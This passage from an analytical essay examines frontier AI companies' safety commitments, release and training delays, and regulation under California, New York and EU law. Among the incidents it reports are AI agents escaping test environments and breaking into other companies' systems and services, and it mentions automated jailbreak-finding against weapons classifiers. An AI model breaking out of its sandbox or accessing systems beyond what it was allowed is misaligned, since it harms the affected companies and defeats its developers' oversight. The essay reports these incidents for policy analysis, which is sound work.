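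OpenAI's other condition, that a change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, should stop this at the first step, provided the company counts seven points as a meaningful increase. It could more easily excuse ten steps of less than a point each.

An extreme case shows the flaw in this reasoning. If two companies release equally dangerous models without safeguards, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would not reduce the risk, because the other would still be available, even though the two together account for the whole increase in risk.

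Anthropic's definition partly guards against this, because it counts only the risks "unavoidably" posed by other systems. A risk from a competitor's model is avoidable if the competitor would add safeguards once Anthropic did. But Anthropic would have to guess how the competitor would respond, and it has an incentive to guess that the competitor would not add them, since that would justify a release. Its promise to report significant absolute risks is a better protection, because the total stays visible even when each company's share looks small.

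### The record so far

The delay to Astra shows that a developer will sometimes delay valuable work while its competitors continue. Anthropic did the same on November 30 when, besides pausing general releases, it postponed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks and said it might extend the delay in January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Unlike the pause on releases, the training delay also slows Anthropic's internal research.

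Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading can have many causes, but investors evidently did not treat the six-week delay as a disaster. This is some evidence against the view that any company that delays alone will be ruined.

The two delays are weak evidence about whether companies keep their written promises. OpenAI acted after its own agents had broken into another company. Amodei described Anthropic's delay as proactive, and no rule in Anthropic's policy clearly required it. Both delays were short, and neither company has yet faced the harder test of a delay long enough to lose its lead.

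Anthropic has also met some of its non-binding goals. One, due by January 1, 2027, was to find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all of its bug bounty participants together. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reached this goal on October 6, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers since April. Anthropic had said beforehand that it was only moderately confident, so success was not assured, but the company both set the goal and judged the result.

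The policies look weak beside those of older industries. A study from December 2025 scored 12 companies' frontier policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

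These scores measure companies' written policies, and a company may act more carefully than its policy requires or ignore it altogether. A score of 34% therefore does not mean that a model is 34% safe. The study's main criticism was that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word, which matters a great deal in judging whether commitments hold under pressure.

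The low scores partly reflect how new the field is. Yet a company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, three times the median, so companies had plenty of room to improve using existing practices. The study came out before Anthropic's version 3, which might score higher for adding regular risk reports but lower for removing the promise to pause.

### What the law adds

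A company that keeps a voluntary commitment can be at a disadvantage against competitors that don't. Laws can reduce that disadvantage by giving every developer the same duty. California, New York and the European Union have each made parts of a frontier AI policy compulsory.

| | Main duty | Serious incidents | Largest penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
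| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | Report within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Report without undue delay | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the company still writes its own framework, and can weaken it later as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

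For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, while a single violation of California's SB 53 would cost at most $1 million. A large developer that obeys SB 53 is probably more worried about its reputation or stricter future laws than about the fine.

SB 53 requires companies to follow their own safety policies, which also gives them a reason to promise less. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework appeared to require. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods. That defence would have been harder to make if the policy had been more precise.

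Anthropic and OpenAI both set out their legal duties in documents separate from their main safety policies, so it is less clear that breaking a promise in the main policy would be illegal, although California's ban on misleading statements might still apply. The separate documents can also cover more than the main policies. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own policy, but a year later it listed the closely related risk of harmful manipulation in its legal framework, so the law has partly restored what the company removed.

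European law comes closest to regulating the risk itself. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. They agreed to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents, and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable.

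The Commission can now evaluate models and restrict their sale (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and it is unclear whether that is enough.

### Whether European law covers research

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers have argued that this puts the Hugging Face incident, and similar incidents at Anthropic, outside the Commission's powers. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended these agents to operate outside the laboratory.

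The Commission can also point to the Act's text, which requires providers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development. That requirement would make little sense if the duties began only when the model was sold. The Commission told Soares's publication that the duties start with a model's main pre-training run and end only when the provider retires it. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation built around placing things on the market, which fits awkwardly with a model that was never sold but still interacted with real systems.

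OpenAI's Internal Model 1 is a particularly hard case because the company never meant to release it. If the model came from the same pre-training run as one that OpenAI sells, the Commission could argue that both belong to a single lifecycle. Without that link, the Commission's case looks weaker.

The exemption makes sense for most research, since a university that trains a small model and never releases it shouldn't need a compliance department. It makes less sense for an agent that can break out of its test environment, because that agent can cause harm without being released. If the lawyers are right, a developer could also avoid most of its European duties by keeping its most dangerous model internal.

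### The reported investigations

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the Office found those documents insufficient. The requests cover the security of test environments, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring of how people use the models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the two companies were under investigation.

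The next step would be formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a December 4 Bloomberg report that these could open in December or be delayed until January. On the record, the Commission says only that it has requested information and is assessing the replies. It has not announced an investigation or found a violation.

Timing could limit any fine. The companies already had duties under the Act when the known break-ins happened, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2. The same was true in May, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report the Act required. A failure that continued after August 2, such as an inadequate risk assessment that was never corrected, might be easier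 to punish.

Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a test. The reports of planned proceedings name only OpenAI and Anthropic. There may be good reasons for that, but competitors will watch whether the Commission treats similar incidents alike.

A fine would not necessarily prevent another break-in. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can say that it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut down the model and moved on to another. He suggests that regulators make clear what they could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the provider solves the problem.

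### A speed limit for everyone

GovAI argued in the spring that if Anthropic saw a collective action problem, it should push harder for regulation. Amodei's November essay partly does this by proposing a law with compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and controls on the overall pace of development. Nolan reports that one of the limits would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly stronger model to help build the next. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own.

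The gap between 14 days and 90 is roughly what one would expect from Anthropic's argument. A company acting alone will accept a small handicap but wants a law before it accepts a large one. The trial may still be useful because it will show whether the company can enforce such a rule on its own researchers.

An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and Amodei opposes a complete halt partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the essay, Amodei answers that the United States can slow China down in other ways and has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. If he is right, American developers could slow down together for some time without losing their lead over China. A developer that slowed down alone would fall behind much sooner, because its closest competitors are other American companies.
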